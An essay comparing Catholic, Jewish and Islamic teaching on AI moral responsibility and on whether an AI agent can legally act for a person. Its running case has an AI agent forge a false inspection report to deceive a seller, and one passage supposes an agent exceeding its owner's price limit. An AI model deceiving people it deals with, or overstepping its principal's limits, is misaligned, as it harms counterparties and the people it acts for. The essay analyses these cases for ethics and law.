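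In paragraph 99, Leo denies that AI systems undergo experiences, have a body, or feel joy or pain. He says they imitate understanding without understanding what they produce, and what people call their learning is "statistical adaptation" without inner growth. He argues that they also have no moral conscience, because they do not judge between good and evil, see the ultimate meaning of a situation, or bear responsibility for the consequences.

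The last of these reasons is nearly circular. In the Catechism, people can assume responsibility because they have a conscience, but Leo infers that AI has no conscience partly from the fact that it does not bear responsibility. AbuTaleb and colleagues' argument from the liability of Muslim scholars has a similar problem. Leo's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI does not judge good and evil.

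Relying heavily on single words in the English text, such as "since", would be unwise. A Vatican official told reporters that the encyclical had no original-language version. When National Catholic Register published *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, the Vatican had not released the Latin, traditionally the master text.

In paragraph 104, Leo argues that AI is not morally neutral, because every technical tool embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises. If a system is designed to treat some lives as less worthy, its design is therefore already wrong, however carefully people use it. Giannini's *La macchina mutevole e l’uomo* starts from a secular view of humanity and also rejects the idea that AI is a neutral tool, citing the influence of its datasets and metrics.

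Whoever uses an instrument therefore also takes on some of its makers' priorities, though this does not make the instrument an accountable person. If developers rewarded the trader's agent for low prices and did not measure honesty, the agent was biased towards forgery before the trader gave it any instructions.

### Claims about current machines and claims about the soul

Some claims in the two documents describe the AI of 2025 and 2026, while others concern what a human being is and would be unaffected by any improvement in machines.

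| Claim | Where it appears | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" | *Antiqua et Nova*, 32 | Better systems |
| Nobody knows the inner workings in full | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 98 | Research |
| AI has no experience, joy or pain | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 99 | Evidence of experience, if people could agree on what would count |
| AI has no body | Both documents | Robots, but only in the thinnest sense of "body" |
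| AI cannot leave a logical and mathematical framework | *Antiqua et Nova*, 31 | Nothing, for a digital computer |
| Human intellect and free will belong to the soul | *Antiqua et Nova*, 17 | No advance in technology |

The claim that only the human being is a moral agent is not qualified by "currently", and it rests on what Catholics believe about the soul. AI's lack of a body would not be enough to support the claim, since Catholics believe that angels have intellect and will without bodies.

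Joshua Hochschild, a Catholic philosopher, agrees with Leo that AI is not conscious but points out that the pope gives no argument for this. In the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026), he supplies reasons Leo could have given. One is the Church's teaching that God creates each human soul directly, so no engineering process could produce one. Another is the common-sense view that cameras don't see colour and thermostats don't feel heat, and that a more complex device is no different. Hochschild concedes that people no longer share this view, especially in the technology industry.

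His most interesting reason is philosophical. When someone understands what a triangle is, she grasps what all triangles have in common. Anything physical, whether a drawing or a pattern of electrical charges, is one particular thing in one place. He concludes that understanding cannot be wholly physical, so a computer, which is wholly physical, does not understand triangles even if it proves theorems about them. A materialist will reply that a particular thing can stand for a whole class, as the printed word "triangle" does. A defender can answer that the word stands for triangles only because a reader interprets it that way. The materialist can then point out that a model's internal representations guide its own output without any reader. Philosophers have argued over versions of this for centuries, and better AI would not settle it, since the argument would apply equally to a flawless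 machine.

A Catholic who believes in the soul can also accept that a machine might have one. *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (Experience Machines, 2026), by Robert Long, an outsider to Catholic theology who works on AI consciousness, summarises such an argument from Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame. Cutter argues that if intelligent aliens arrived, it would be unreasonable to rule out that they had souls, even though their bodies and history would differ from ours. He then suggests that God gives a soul to any physical system that could make use of one. A human body can use a soul and a rock cannot, and Cutter thinks the difference lies in how the body functions. A machine organised in a sufficiently similar way might then qualify, and Cutter gives this at least middling credence. Alan Turing had made a similar suggestion, that engineers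 might be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

The weak step in Cutter's argument is the one from aliens to machines. Aliens would be living things, and a Catholic can reasonably treat life as part of what makes a body fit for a soul. The Vatican also teaches in *Antiqua et Nova* that body and soul form a single nature, which fits poorly with the idea of a finished machine later receiving a soul. Cutter's argument assumes that only function matters, which the Vatican rejects.

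Long points to a later sentence of the encyclical that seems to rule out future systems too: "No computational system, however sophisticated, can create" a conscience that tells good from evil. Read literally, this would not refute Cutter, because he does not think machines create souls. In Catholic teaching, parents do not create their children's souls either. Leo very probably meant that no machine could have a conscience, but he did not address the possibility that God might give it one.

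### Unknown workings and a confident denial

Critics have focused on the tension between paragraphs 98 and 99. If nobody fully knows what happens inside these systems, it is hard to see how Leo can be sure that they feel and understand nothing. Berg (2026), in *Will the Pope Owe an Apology to AI?*, calls the denial overconfident and says Leo ignores a growing body of research. According to Santa Clara University's *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness?*, other critics complain that he does not engage with arguments for AI consciousness.

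The paragraphs do not strictly contradict each other. We can know that a clock doesn't feel time passing without opening it, because we know what kind of thing a clock is. Leo could likewise know what kind of thing a model is without knowing its mechanism. But we are so sure about clocks partly because clockmakers design every part, and Leo has just written that AI developers do not. His certainty has to come from philosophy or theology, and paragraph 99 offers little of either.

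The evidence on the other side is also thin. At the encyclical's launch, Olah (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the internal structure of models, reported signs of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A state can function like fear, for instance by making a system more cautious, without anyone feeling afraid, and Olah said that he did not know what the findings meant. He also said that commercial pressure influences every leading AI laboratory, including his own. It is hard to guess how that pressure would affect his account, because a company may like its product to seem profound but would probably not want duties towards it.

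Berg's experiments found that language models report conscious experience much more often when researchers suppress the internal circuits associated with deception. Berg suspects that training has taught the models to deny an inner life. A more ordinary explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who describe themselves honestly report experiences, so a model with less "deception" might simply write more like an honest person. The experiment is a reason to distrust the models' denials, but it does not make their claims of experience trustworthy. The same caution applies to *Cultivated, Not Built*, an essay in which an AI system presses the objection about paragraphs 98 and 99 in the first person.

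Most of these critics ask whether AI can feel, because they worry about mistreating it. Whether AI can be to blame is a separate question. Italian has one word, *coscienza*, for both consciousness and conscience, and Czerny (2026), in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, paired the two as one of the themes of the launch. Catholic teaching has to distinguish them here, because a dog feels pain and joy but Catholics do not think it can sin.

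So if Berg were right about experience, Leo would have to withdraw part of paragraph 99, but the machine would still lack knowledge of the moral law and free consent to break it. Olah's report of introspection comes closest to the conditions for blame, because conscience requires people to be present to themselves. But the Catechism describes someone who examines his conduct with God as witness, and a model that detects some of its own internal states does much less. The admission in paragraph 98 therefore weakens Leo's denial of experience much more than his denial of responsibility.

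### Dignity without abilities

Both documents hold that human worth does not depend on ability. *Antiqua et Nova* gives the examples of an unborn child and an unconscious person, who keep their dignity although they cannot use their abilities. Leo writes that dignity is a gift from God, which people neither earn nor lose, and he calls the idea that they must justify their worth insidious. Yet when he rejects the comparison of AI with human beings, he lists things that AI cannot do or feel, which looks like the standard he has just condemned.

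The two positions are compatible if dignity and responsibility are separate, as they already are in canon law. An infant, or an adult who habitually lacks reason, has full dignity but cannot commit an offence. A lack of ability can therefore excuse a being from blame without lowering its worth, so Leo can consistently cite AI's missing abilities to show that it is not responsible.

If an unconscious man keeps his dignity without any working abilities, then Leo cannot show that AI has no dignity by pointing to the abilities it lacks. He needs the claim that God created human beings, and not machines, in the divine image. The Vatican similarly describes reason as intrinsic to human nature, "whether exercised well or poorly". On this view, an infant has a rational nature but cannot yet use it, while a machine may perform like a reasoner without having that nature. A non-believer may reasonably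 find this unpersuasive, since so much depends on a difference that no behaviour would reveal.

Some of Leo's supporters would like a firmer basis for human uniqueness that more people can share. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt agrees that human beings are unique but thinks this needs no theological foundation. He describes a robot finishing a half marathon in Beijing without sweating or showing pride or exhaustion. The example works well for that robot, but unlike the doctrine of the soul, a secular defence built on what machines visibly lack would need regular revision as they improve.

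Berg compares Leo's certainty about AI with the Church's long tolerance of slavery, for which Leo apologises in the same encyclical. Kravcenko, in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, also warns that certainty about machines may repeat historic failures. This is a reasonable argument for humility, but the parallel is loose. Berg quotes a fifteenth-century papal bull that authorised "reducing persons to perpetual slavery". The bull described the enslaved as persons, so the Church's error there concerned what people owe to persons, whereas the dispute about AI is over whether there is a person at all. Berg grants that the humanity of slaves was self-evident and that the case for AI is speculative.

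### The agent, the trader and the false report

Under both documents, the trader's AI agent bears no blame for the false inspection report. A Catholic who finds paragraph 99 overconfident should probably agree, because nothing in the case suggests that the agent recognised that the report wronged the seller and freely consented to it.

If the trader had asked for the false report, he would be the deceiver and the agent his instrument. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican calls it immoral to use AI to deceive. But the trader wanted only a good price, and did not will the deception as an end or as a means. His responsibility then depends on whether he could have foreseen and avoided it. If he had already caught the agent inventing documents, he could have done both, since he had reason to read the emails before they went out.

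The Catholic test may find a trader at fault even if he had no earlier warning from his own agent, because the Catechism also holds people responsible for what they should have known. By late 2026 it is common knowledge that AI systems sometimes make things up. A dealer who lets one negotiate unsupervised every week is rather like a driver who never learned the traffic laws. Someone buying a single machine for a workshop has a better excuse.

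This kind of carelessness is at most a venial sin, because the trader lacked full knowledge of what the agent was doing. If he suspected forgery and chose not to look, his pretended ignorance makes his sin worse. The developers face the same questions about what they could foresee and avoid, and paragraph 104 adds a question about what they built the agent to reward.

The trader's position changes when he learns the truth after the sale, as it does in Islamic law. The Catechism lists fraud among grave matters, so if he then deliberately keeps the money and stays silent, the conditions for mortal sin appear to be met. Catholics must still leave the judgement of the trader himself to God.

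## Who can act for another in Jewish and Islamic law

The trader in Case A thinks he has bought a used machine through emails that an AI agent wrote for him. Whether the purchase is his depends on who can act for another person. Jewish and Muslim jurists treat that question separately from blame, so a being that cannot sin might still be able to convey an offer.

### "A person's agent is like himself"

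The main source for *shelichut* (agency) is the second chapter of Kiddushin, the Talmud's tractate on betrothal. It opens with a ruling that a man may betroth a woman in person or through an agent, and that she may accept in person or through her own agent. If the groom's agent hands over the ring in another town, the groom becomes betrothed, not the agent. People also appointed agents to deliver divorce documents, to buy and sell, and to set aside the priests' share of a crop (*teruma*).

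The rabbis of the Talmud looked for a verse to support acting through an agent. In Sefaria's text of Kiddushin 41b, Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha finds it in the command that the whole assembly of Israel slaughter the paschal lamb (Exodus 12:6). Only one person slaughters for each group, yet the Torah credits everyone with the act, so he concludes that a person's agent is like himself.

One verse could not establish the whole rule, though. If the Torah allowed agents only for offerings, someone could object that priests do most of the work on offerings anyway. If it allowed them only for teruma, someone could object that a farmer can set teruma aside by thought alone. The Torah also allows agents for divorce, but divorce is not a sacred matter, so that permission does not establish the rule for sacrifices. Divorce and the lamb together are enough to establish the rule, so the words "you also"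 in the verse on teruma (Numbers 18:28) are not needed for it. Rabbi Yannai used them to require that agents be members of the covenant, like the people who appoint them.

Rabbi Yonatan, however, took the verse about the lamb to mean that a single lamb could serve all Israel. The Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 1* notes that rabbis who read it this way had to derive agency from somewhere else.

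In Jewish law, an agent's act counts as the principal's, except when the duty falls on the principal's own body. Isaiah di Trani, a medieval Italian commentator, asked why a man cannot tell his friend to sit in the festival booth or put on tefillin (leather prayer boxes) for him. He answered that God imposed those duties on the man's own body. But in a divorce, the husband is still the one who divorces, whoever delivers the document. *Halakhic Agency (Sheliḥut) and Artificial Intelligence*, in the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics, includes a later discussion of this passage among its sources. By di Trani's reasoning, a robot could not fulfill its owner's duty by wearing tefillin, and neither could a rabbi.

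### Understanding and obligation

Maimonides applies two tests in his chapter on *Who May Serve as an Agent*. An agent must have *da'at*, the understanding that gives an act legal effect, and must belong to the covenant that binds the principal. The first test excludes the deaf-mute (in the classical definition, a person who can neither hear nor speak), the mentally incompetent and the minor, who can neither be agents nor appoint them. Maimonides lets women and slaves act as agents in business because they have da'at and must keep at least some of the commandments. The Conservative movement's law committee revised the classification of deaf people in 2011.

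Maimonides illustrates the test with a father who sends his young son to a shopkeeper for oil. The shopkeeper gives the boy the oil and a coin in change, and the boy loses both. The shopkeeper must pay, because the father sent the boy only to say that he wanted oil, and the shopkeeper should have sent it back with somebody mature. If the father had told the shopkeeper to send it with the boy, the father would bear the loss. The boy has no legal power in either case, so liability depends on which adult chose to rely on him.

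Under Torah law a minor's purchases do not bind anyone, but according to Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sales 29.6*, the Sages allowed minors and deaf-mutes to buy and sell so that they could support themselves. This exception resembles the Islamic rule for the discerning child, but it does not let a minor act as an agent for others.

The second test is whether the agent is subject to the commandment in question (*bar chiyuva*). Rabbi Yohanan ruled that a slave could not accept a divorce document for a woman, because the laws of betrothal and divorce did not apply to him. Maimonides excludes non-Jews from every kind of agency for a Jew. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) shows that later authorities were less strict about business. Rabbi Moshe Sofer (1762–1839) accepted a non-Jew's act of acquisition for a Jew where the two legal systems had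 similar rules of agency. Rabbi Shneur Zalman Fradkin of Lublin (1830–1902) held that non-Jews could do business for Jews but not fulfil commandments for them.

An AI system belongs to no covenant, so it cannot be an agent for a ritual act. In business, where some authorities have relaxed the covenant test, its exclusion rests mostly on da'at (understanding) and is less obvious. Current AI agents follow instructions and compare prices better than many adults do. A bright eleven-year-old boy does too, but the law excludes him by age regardless of ability, a rule that a shopkeeper can easily apply. A rabbinic court would probably treat software the same way, if only because nobody has a better test of its understanding.

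### The elephant and the monkey

In Jewish law, someone who cannot be an agent can still carry things as a messenger. On the Sabbath, Jews may walk only a limited distance beyond their town. Someone who needs to go further can arrange beforehand for food to be left at a chosen spot, which then counts as their residence for the day and moves the limit. This arrangement is called an *eruv*. According to the Mishnah in Hadran's *Eruvin 31*, the eruv is invalid if a person sends the food with a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person, a minor, or someone who rejects the rule of eruv. It is valid if the sender tells a competent person to receive the food from the messenger and put it in place. Another early teaching applies the same rule to a trained elephant and a monkey.

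Because the animal might never arrive, Rav Hisda limited the ruling to cases where the sender stands and watches until it does. The person at the other end might also fail to take the food, but Rav Yehiel replied that the law presumes an agent carries out his task, though nobody proposed a similar presumption for monkeys. Rav Nahman refused to rely on the presumption about agents in matters of Torah law, while Rav Sheshet, whose view appears in Hadran's *Eruvin 32*, relied on it for both Torah and rabbinic law.

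The ruling treats carrying the food and placing it differently because, as My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 31* explains, only placing it has legal significance and so needs a competent agent. The rabbis were more lenient with another kind of eruv, which joins neighbouring courtyards into one domain. A minor may collect the food for that eruv, since the domains already exist and nobody has to establish a new residence.

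Medieval rabbis used the same distinction for divorce. A husband's bill of divorce (*get*) must reach his wife through him or a valid agent, but the only traveller going to her town might be a non-Jew. Following Rabbenu Tam, the leading French authority of the twelfth century, husbands in Germany and France gave the document to such a traveller and appointed a Jew in the wife's town, in writing, to deliver it. Rabbis called the traveller's carrying of the document a mere "act of a monkey" (*ma'aseh kof*). Later authorities used the same reasoning to justify sending a get by post or courier, and a drone could presumably carry one on the same terms.

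Nevins's responsum covers Sabbath work done by machines, life-and-death decisions by autonomous systems, and whether a robot could fulfil a commandment. The Conservative movement's law committee adopted it by 18 votes to 0. Nevins inferred from the eruv and the get that, in general, competent people must begin and complete the act, but almost anything may carry it in between. He classed AI as a tool, at least for now.

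His machines follow "if…then" rules and cannot refuse an order within their operating limits. This no longer describes AI agents well, but the pattern still holds, because an elephant also chooses its own path and may refuse to walk.

A more serious difficulty is that the elephant or monkey in Eruvin delivers the food it was given and does not choose it. The trader's AI agent started with the trader's wish for a good price and wrote the offer itself. The case in Eruvin fits an AI agent that passes on the trader's offer, or one that drafts offers for the trader to approve. It is much harder to apply to an agent that settles the terms alone.

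Nevins (2025) returned to shelichut in *Chukat 5785*, after companies began selling AI agents that make appointments and buy plane tickets. A true agent must answer for what he does, so Nevins asks what consequences an AI could suffer, such as shame, fines or execution. He concludes that people should not give machines autonomous power if the machines cannot answer for their acts and nobody effectively oversees them. His tone is stricter than in the responsum, but his conclusion is consistent with the eruv case, in which Rav Hisda also required the sender to stand and watch.

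### When an agent departs from instructions

Under Jewish law, a human agent who breaks his instructions loses the power to act for his principal. The principal can say, "I sent you to act for my benefit and not to my detriment." Grossman's *Free Agent* (2021) contrasts this with secular law, in which someone who merely appears to have authority can generally bind the principal. In Jewish law, ordinary buyers and sellers of goods must accept a price that is wrong by less than a sixth, but a principal can cancel the sale if his agent got the price wrong by any amount.

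In divorce, an agent must follow the husband's instructions almost to the letter. If a husband tells his agent to deliver the get only in the house and the agent delivers it in the attic, the divorce is void. It is also void if the husband said to use the right hand and the agent used the left. In a less clear case, the husband told the agent to collect an item from the wife and then give her the get, but the agent gave her the get first. Rabbi Yohanan invalidated the divorce and Reish Lakish upheld it.

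The Talmud also discusses agents who pass on their task, as AI agents now do when they hand parts of a job to other AI agents. If the husband said "deliver this", the agent may generally send it with someone else, at least if the agent falls ill, but usually not if the husband said "*you* deliver this". Mar bar Rav Ashi held that every agent in the chain draws authority from the husband, so they all lose it when he dies. By the same reasoning, an AI agent would lose its authority to place orders when its owner dies.

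Maimonides also protects the other party to a sale, depending on what that party knew. If the agent said he was acting for someone else and then broke his instructions, the sale is void, even if the buyer has already taken the goods. If he kept quiet, the sale binds the agent himself, who must settle with his principal. A broker told not to sell for less than 100 who sells for 50 must pay the missing 50 himself.

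An agent may also carry out only part of his instructions. In *Mishnayos Meilah Perek 6 Mishnah 4*, a householder gives his agent two coins that belong to the Temple and asks for an etrog, a citron used at the festival of Sukkot. The agent spends one coin on an etrog and the other on a pomegranate. Both men are liable for misusing Temple property, the householder for the coin spent as he asked and the agent for the other. Rabbi Yehuda exempts the householder because he can say he wanted a large etrog worth both coins.

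Sefaria's *Introductions to the Babylonian Talmud, Meilah, Summary of Perek VI* adds that unspoken wishes do not count. A householder who asks for money from the window cannot object afterwards that he meant a different window. The same chapter says that if he sends the coins with a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person or a minor, he is liable if they do what he told them, although they are not agents. Rabbi Yohanan explained this by comparing them to the elephant and the monkey. If they do something else, the shopkeeper who spends the coin is liable. These rules are probably the closest classical match for an AI agent. The sender is responsible for what the messenger does within his spoken instructions, and beyond them there is no agent to take over responsibility.

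### Agency in Islamic law

Islamic law calls the contract of agency *wakala*. The principal must have the power to do the act himself, and the agent must be able to understand it. A non-Muslim can trade as a Muslim's agent, so Islamic law decides who can be an agent mainly by intellect, while Jewish law considers both da'at and obligation.

Hanafi jurists require little legal capacity of an agent. The Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s based on Hanafi law, requires an agent to be sane and discerning but not to have reached puberty. An eight-year-old who understands buying and selling can therefore buy a donkey for a neighbour, and the neighbour takes on the rights and duties under the contract. Shafi'i jurists generally require an agent to be an adult.

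The Majalla also separates an agent from a messenger. A servant who buys goods from a merchant on his master's orders is an agent. If the master has already agreed on the price and sends the servant to fetch the goods, the servant is a messenger. This resembles the difference between placing the eruv and carrying it. The trader's AI agent bargained over the price, so it did the work of an agent, though it lacks the legal capacity to be one.

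Some sales require no agent or spoken agreement. A customer puts a coin on the baker's counter and takes a loaf, and most Muslim jurists accept this sale by conduct (*mu'atah*) because the exchange shows that both sides consent. The traditional Shafi'i view required a spoken offer and acceptance, although later Shafi'is, including al-Nawawi, accepted the practice. A vending machine works in the same way. The owner has set the price and the customer pays it, so the sale doesn't depend on whether the machine has an intellect.

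### Software that trades

Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement when set conditions are met, began as fixed scripts of this kind. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy addressed them in Resolution 230, adopted in Dubai in 2019. AI agents pose a different problem because they can renegotiate the terms. Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, accept that sale by conduct can cover automatic execution, since the parties consent when they agree to use the program. They doubt that it covers an AI agent that bargains, because it is unclear whose offer the program is making or whether the user consented to it. They call this uncertainty algorithmic *gharar*, after the kind of uncertainty that can invalidate a contract in Islamic law.

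Saparwadi and colleagues conclude that AI lacks the intellect to be a party to a contract. They compare it to the slaves whom masters authorised to trade in classical commerce. They treat AI's dealings as a restricted agency (*wakala muqayyada*), in which the principal sets the limits and bears the liability. Where several people are involved, they would spread the loss through guarantees and mutual insurance.

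The comparison with the slave is weaker than it looks. An authorised slave was usually a sane adult, and the master's permission lifted a restriction on legal capacity that the slave already had. Software has no legal capacity, so permission cannot do the same for it. Saparwadi and colleagues partly concede this by classing their argument as *qiyas al-adna*, an analogy in which the reason for the rule applies less strongly to the new case.

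Under Hanafi law, if a slave authorised to trade fell into debt, creditors could have the slave sold to pay them, and the master did not owe the rest. Applied to AI, this rule would limit a seller's claim to the value of the software and perhaps its trading account. Saparwadi and colleagues adopt the classical law on the slave's power to trade but not on the slave's debts.

Other writers reject the idea that an AI program can be an agent. *Legal Capacity of the Intelligent Facilitator and its Impact on Responsibility* (2021) argues that calling a program an agent assumes what has to be proved, because the program lacks consciousness and discernment however expert it becomes. The article uses "facilitator" in its title but "intelligent agent" in the text, following other researchers. In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues consider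 systems that rebalance investment portfolios or sell assets without human involvement. They permit AI in Islamic finance as a supporting tool and leave responsibility with the people or companies that use it.

Everyone in this dispute holds a person or company responsible, but their disagreement changes the outcome when the software exceeds its limits. Suppose the trader had set a maximum of 50,000 and the AI agent accepted a price of 58,000. If the agent is a mere channel for the trader's consent, the trader has agreed to 58,000. If it is a restricted agent, the purchase does not bind the trader unless he approves it, and the seller may lose a sale he thought he had made.

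Classical law softens this result for the seller, because a human agent who exceeds his instructions can become the buyer himself, as Maimonides' undisclosed agent does. Software cannot, because it has no *dhimma* (legal capacity to bear obligations) for the debt to attach to, so treating it as an agent protects the user at the seller's expense. Treating it as a channel seems fairer when the seller could not have known about the limit. Maimonides' shopkeeper case supports this view, since a trader who puts an AI agent in charge of his emails has in effect told the seller to send the oil with the child.

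The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has not settled the matter. Its secretary general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, discussed AI agents at an Islamic finance conference in Doha on 16 June 2026. According to the academy's report, *His Excellency the Secretary-General of the Academy Affirms the Importance of Directing…* (2026), Sano said that ethical and Sharia responsibility should remain with humans, and that the academy needs to understand such systems before it rules on them. The speech was not a ruling, but his position would make it hard to treat an AI agent as responsible for its own contracts.

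### The purchase in Case A

If the trader and the seller took their dispute to a rabbinic court, the court would probably treat the purchase as the trader's own. The AI agent is not a legal agent, so the trader either bought the machine using the AI as a tool or did not buy it at all. In Jewish law, agreeing a price does not complete a sale of movable goods. The buyer normally has to take possession of them. When the trader or his staff collect the machine, knowing the price, competent people complete the sale, and the emails are only part of what came before it.

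The trader asked for a good price, not a false report, and the Mishnah's division between the etrog and the pomegranate suggests that the purchase counts as his act but the forgery does not. A human agent would be responsible for the forgery himself, since Jewish law generally recognises no agency for wrongdoing, as the commentary *Kiddushin 42a-b* (2016) explains, but here there is no human agent. The rule about departing from instructions does not help the seller much either, because it mainly protects principals whose agents have harmed them, and this principal gained 10,000.

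The seller has a better argument in the law of unfair prices (*ona'ah*). If the price was wrong by more than a sixth of the machine's value, he can cancel the sale, and if it was wrong by exactly a sixth, he can claim the difference. The gap was 10,000, so he can cancel if the machine was worth less than 60,000. If it was worth more, he would have to argue that he sold it in the mistaken belief that it had faults. In either case, he does not need to show who wrote the report.

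The result in Islamic law is similar. The sale is valid if the AI agent is a channel for the trader's consent. It is also valid if the AI is a restricted agent, because it bought what the trader wanted at a price he was happy to pay. But the Majalla lets a party cancel a sale if the other party deceived him and the price was grossly unfair. For ordinary goods, a gap of a twentieth of the value is enough, so the seller could cancel if the machine was worth up to 200,000. Later Hanafi jurists gave the same right to a person deceived by a broker, so the trader could not keep the bargain on the ground that the lie was not his.

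If he had read and approved the emails before they went out, he would have been the watchful sender Rav Hisda had in mind, and the report would have been his own.

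## Who is guilty when an agent does wrong in Jewish law

If a man sends an agent to buy an ox, the ox belongs to the sender, but if he sends the agent to steal one, the agent is usually the thief. The rabbis of the Talmud stated this exception to the law of agency as "there is no agency for transgression" (*ein shaliach lidvar averah*). The rule works well when both people are competent adults, but the rabbis found it harder to apply when the sender used something that could not itself be a thief. Two of them explained such cases differently, and their explanations give different results for a machine that can refuse a request.

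### Whose words to obey

The rule comes up in a discussion of a Mishnah in Bava Kamma, the tractate on damages. If a man sends a fire with a competent adult and it burns someone's property, the adult is liable. The rabbis in Kiddushin 42b ask why the sender is not liable, since a person's agent is like himself. In the translation in Sefaria's *The Algorithm Ate My Homework*, they answer by asking whose words a person should obey when the words of the Master conflict with the words of the student. The Master is God and the student is the human sender. An agent who obeys the sender anyway has acted on his own account.

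Joshua Falk, who wrote a commentary on the *Shulchan Arukh* around 1600, justified the rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing by arguing that the sender can say he never thought the agent would do it, according to Dafyomi.co.il's *The Reason Why Ein Shali'ach l'Devar Aveirah*. Tosafot, the medieval French and German glosses on the Talmud, contain a similar idea. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* explains it as meaning that the sender was probably not serious, so he never really appointed an agent.

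The sender still bears some blame. Nevins cites Maimonides on a man who tells another to break a third person's dishes and promises him that he will not have to pay. The one who breaks the dishes must pay, but Maimonides calls the man who told him to do it wicked and a partner in the sin. For murder, Shammai went further and held the sender liable, relying on the prophet Nathan's rebuke of King David, who had Uriah killed in battle: "you killed him with the sword of Ammon". All Daf's *Shali'ach l'Devar Aveirah b'Shogeg* records the opposing view, that only the killer is liable, and also a reading of Shammai in which he meant only that the sender is liable before Heaven.

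The rabbis also derived the rule from two cases in the Torah. A thief who has someone else slaughter or sell a stolen sheep must himself pay four times its value, and a person who misuses Temple property through an agent is also liable. The rabbis reasoned that one case would have been enough to teach that people are generally liable for wrongs done through an agent, so they treated both as exceptions.

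Later authorities disagreed about whether the rule rests on the argument about the Master or on the Torah's wording. If it rests on the argument, it should not apply when the agent has no reason to refuse. Siegel, in *Shelichut le-Dvar Aveira and the Heter Mekhira*, connects this disagreement to whether the forbidden act takes legal effect. Rabbenu Gershom, a German authority of around the year 1000, forbade men to divorce their wives against their will. If a husband sends an agent to carry out such a divorce, the husband may escape punishment, but the couple need to know whether they are still married. The Noda be-Yehuda, an eighteenth-century authority, ruled that they are.

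### Why a courtyard can make its owner a thief

In Jewish law, people can acquire things through a courtyard they own. If a lost object that nobody can claim lands in a woman's enclosed yard, it becomes hers without her touching it. The rabbis in the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* disagree about why. Rabbi Yannai compared the courtyard to its owner's hand, so even a young girl could acquire things through hers. Abba Kohen Bardela compared it to an agent, so a young girl could not, because she cannot appoint an agent.

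Treating a yard as its owner's agent creates a problem in the law of theft. Exodus 22:3 makes a thief pay double if the stolen animal is found in his possession, and early rabbis took this to include his roof, yard and enclosure. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, gives the case of a man who shuts his gate on an animal that has wandered into his yard, intending to steal it. If the yard is his agent, he has become a thief through an agent, which the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing is supposed to prevent.

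Ravina, a Babylonian rabbi, replied that the rule covers only an agent who is *bar chiyuva*, subject to the prohibition. A courtyard is not, so its owner is liable. Someone objected that this would also make a man liable for telling a married woman or a slave to steal, because neither had property from which a court could collect. The answer was that both are subject to the law against theft but cannot pay yet. The woman must pay if she is divorced, and the slave must pay if he is freed.

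Rav Sama gave a different reason. The rule applies only to an agent who can choose whether to carry out the errand. A courtyard has no choice about what people put in it, so its owner is liable.

The two answers agree about the courtyard, so the rabbis looked for cases where they differ. In one, a priest tells an ordinary Israelite to betroth a divorced woman on his behalf. Priests may not marry divorced women, though ordinary Israelites may. In another, a man asks a woman to round the corners of a small boy's hair, which the Torah forbids men to do but not women.

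| Who or what acts | Subject to the prohibition? | Able to refuse? | Sender guilty, by Ravina's test | Sender guilty, by Rav Sama's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent adult told to steal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Courtyard | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israelite sent by a priest | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Woman asked to round a boy's hair | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Tosafot make Ravina's test more exact. An Israelite who betroths a divorcee on a priest's behalf does break a law, since he helps the priest to sin. Tosafot hold that this does not make him bar chiyuva (subject to the obligation), because he could have betrothed her for himself without sinning. So the test is whether the act would be wrong if the agent did it on his own behalf, and a general duty not to help wrongdoers is not enough to meet it.

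Nevins concludes from this passage that the two rabbis' positions are compatible, and that the rule requires an agent who can both resist and face the consequences. That is a reasonable position for a modern rabbi, but it is hard to find in the Talmud, because the passage ends with the two tests giving opposite results.

The table does not cover someone who is subject to the prohibition but cannot refuse. Rabbi Di Boton later held that a sender who forces and intimidates an agent is guilty himself. The *Sha'ar ha-Melekh*, an eighteenth-century commentary, disagrees.

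### How later authorities chose

Moshe Isserles followed Ravina in his note to the section on agents in the *Shulchan Arukh* (Choshen Mishpat 182), where he wrote that someone who is not *bar chiyuva* (subject to the obligation) can be an agent even for a transgression. In a later section (348), on theft, he gave this only as the view of some authorities.

Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century commentator known as the Shach, followed Rav Sama. According to Dafyomi.co.il, he relied partly on a report by Meir Abulafia, a medieval Spanish authority. Abulafia reported that Ravina said nothing when Rav Sama gave his answer in front of him, which suggested that Ravina had changed his mind. This silence is missing from ordinary copies of the Talmud, but the Shach thought those copies were abridged and said he had seen an old text that included it. Even if the report is right, the silence is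 fairly weak evidence, because a man may keep silent for many reasons. But the Shach also had several medieval authorities on his side. He concluded that a courtyard is the only "agent" through which a person can steal.

Rabbis also disagreed about whether the sender is guilty when the agent does not know he is doing wrong. Suppose a thief asks his neighbour to fetch an ox from another man's barn, and the neighbour does so, believing the ox is the thief's. Tosafot hold the thief guilty, because the neighbour has no reason to refuse and the thief expects him to obey. Siegel reports that Isserles accepted this. The Shach disagreed, arguing that the law against theft applies to the neighbour even when he is unaware of breaking it, and that he could still have declined to go. The Shach also pointed out that Joab, the general who arranged Uriah's death on David's orders, may have assumed that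 David had a good reason, yet most rabbis did not treat David as the killer.

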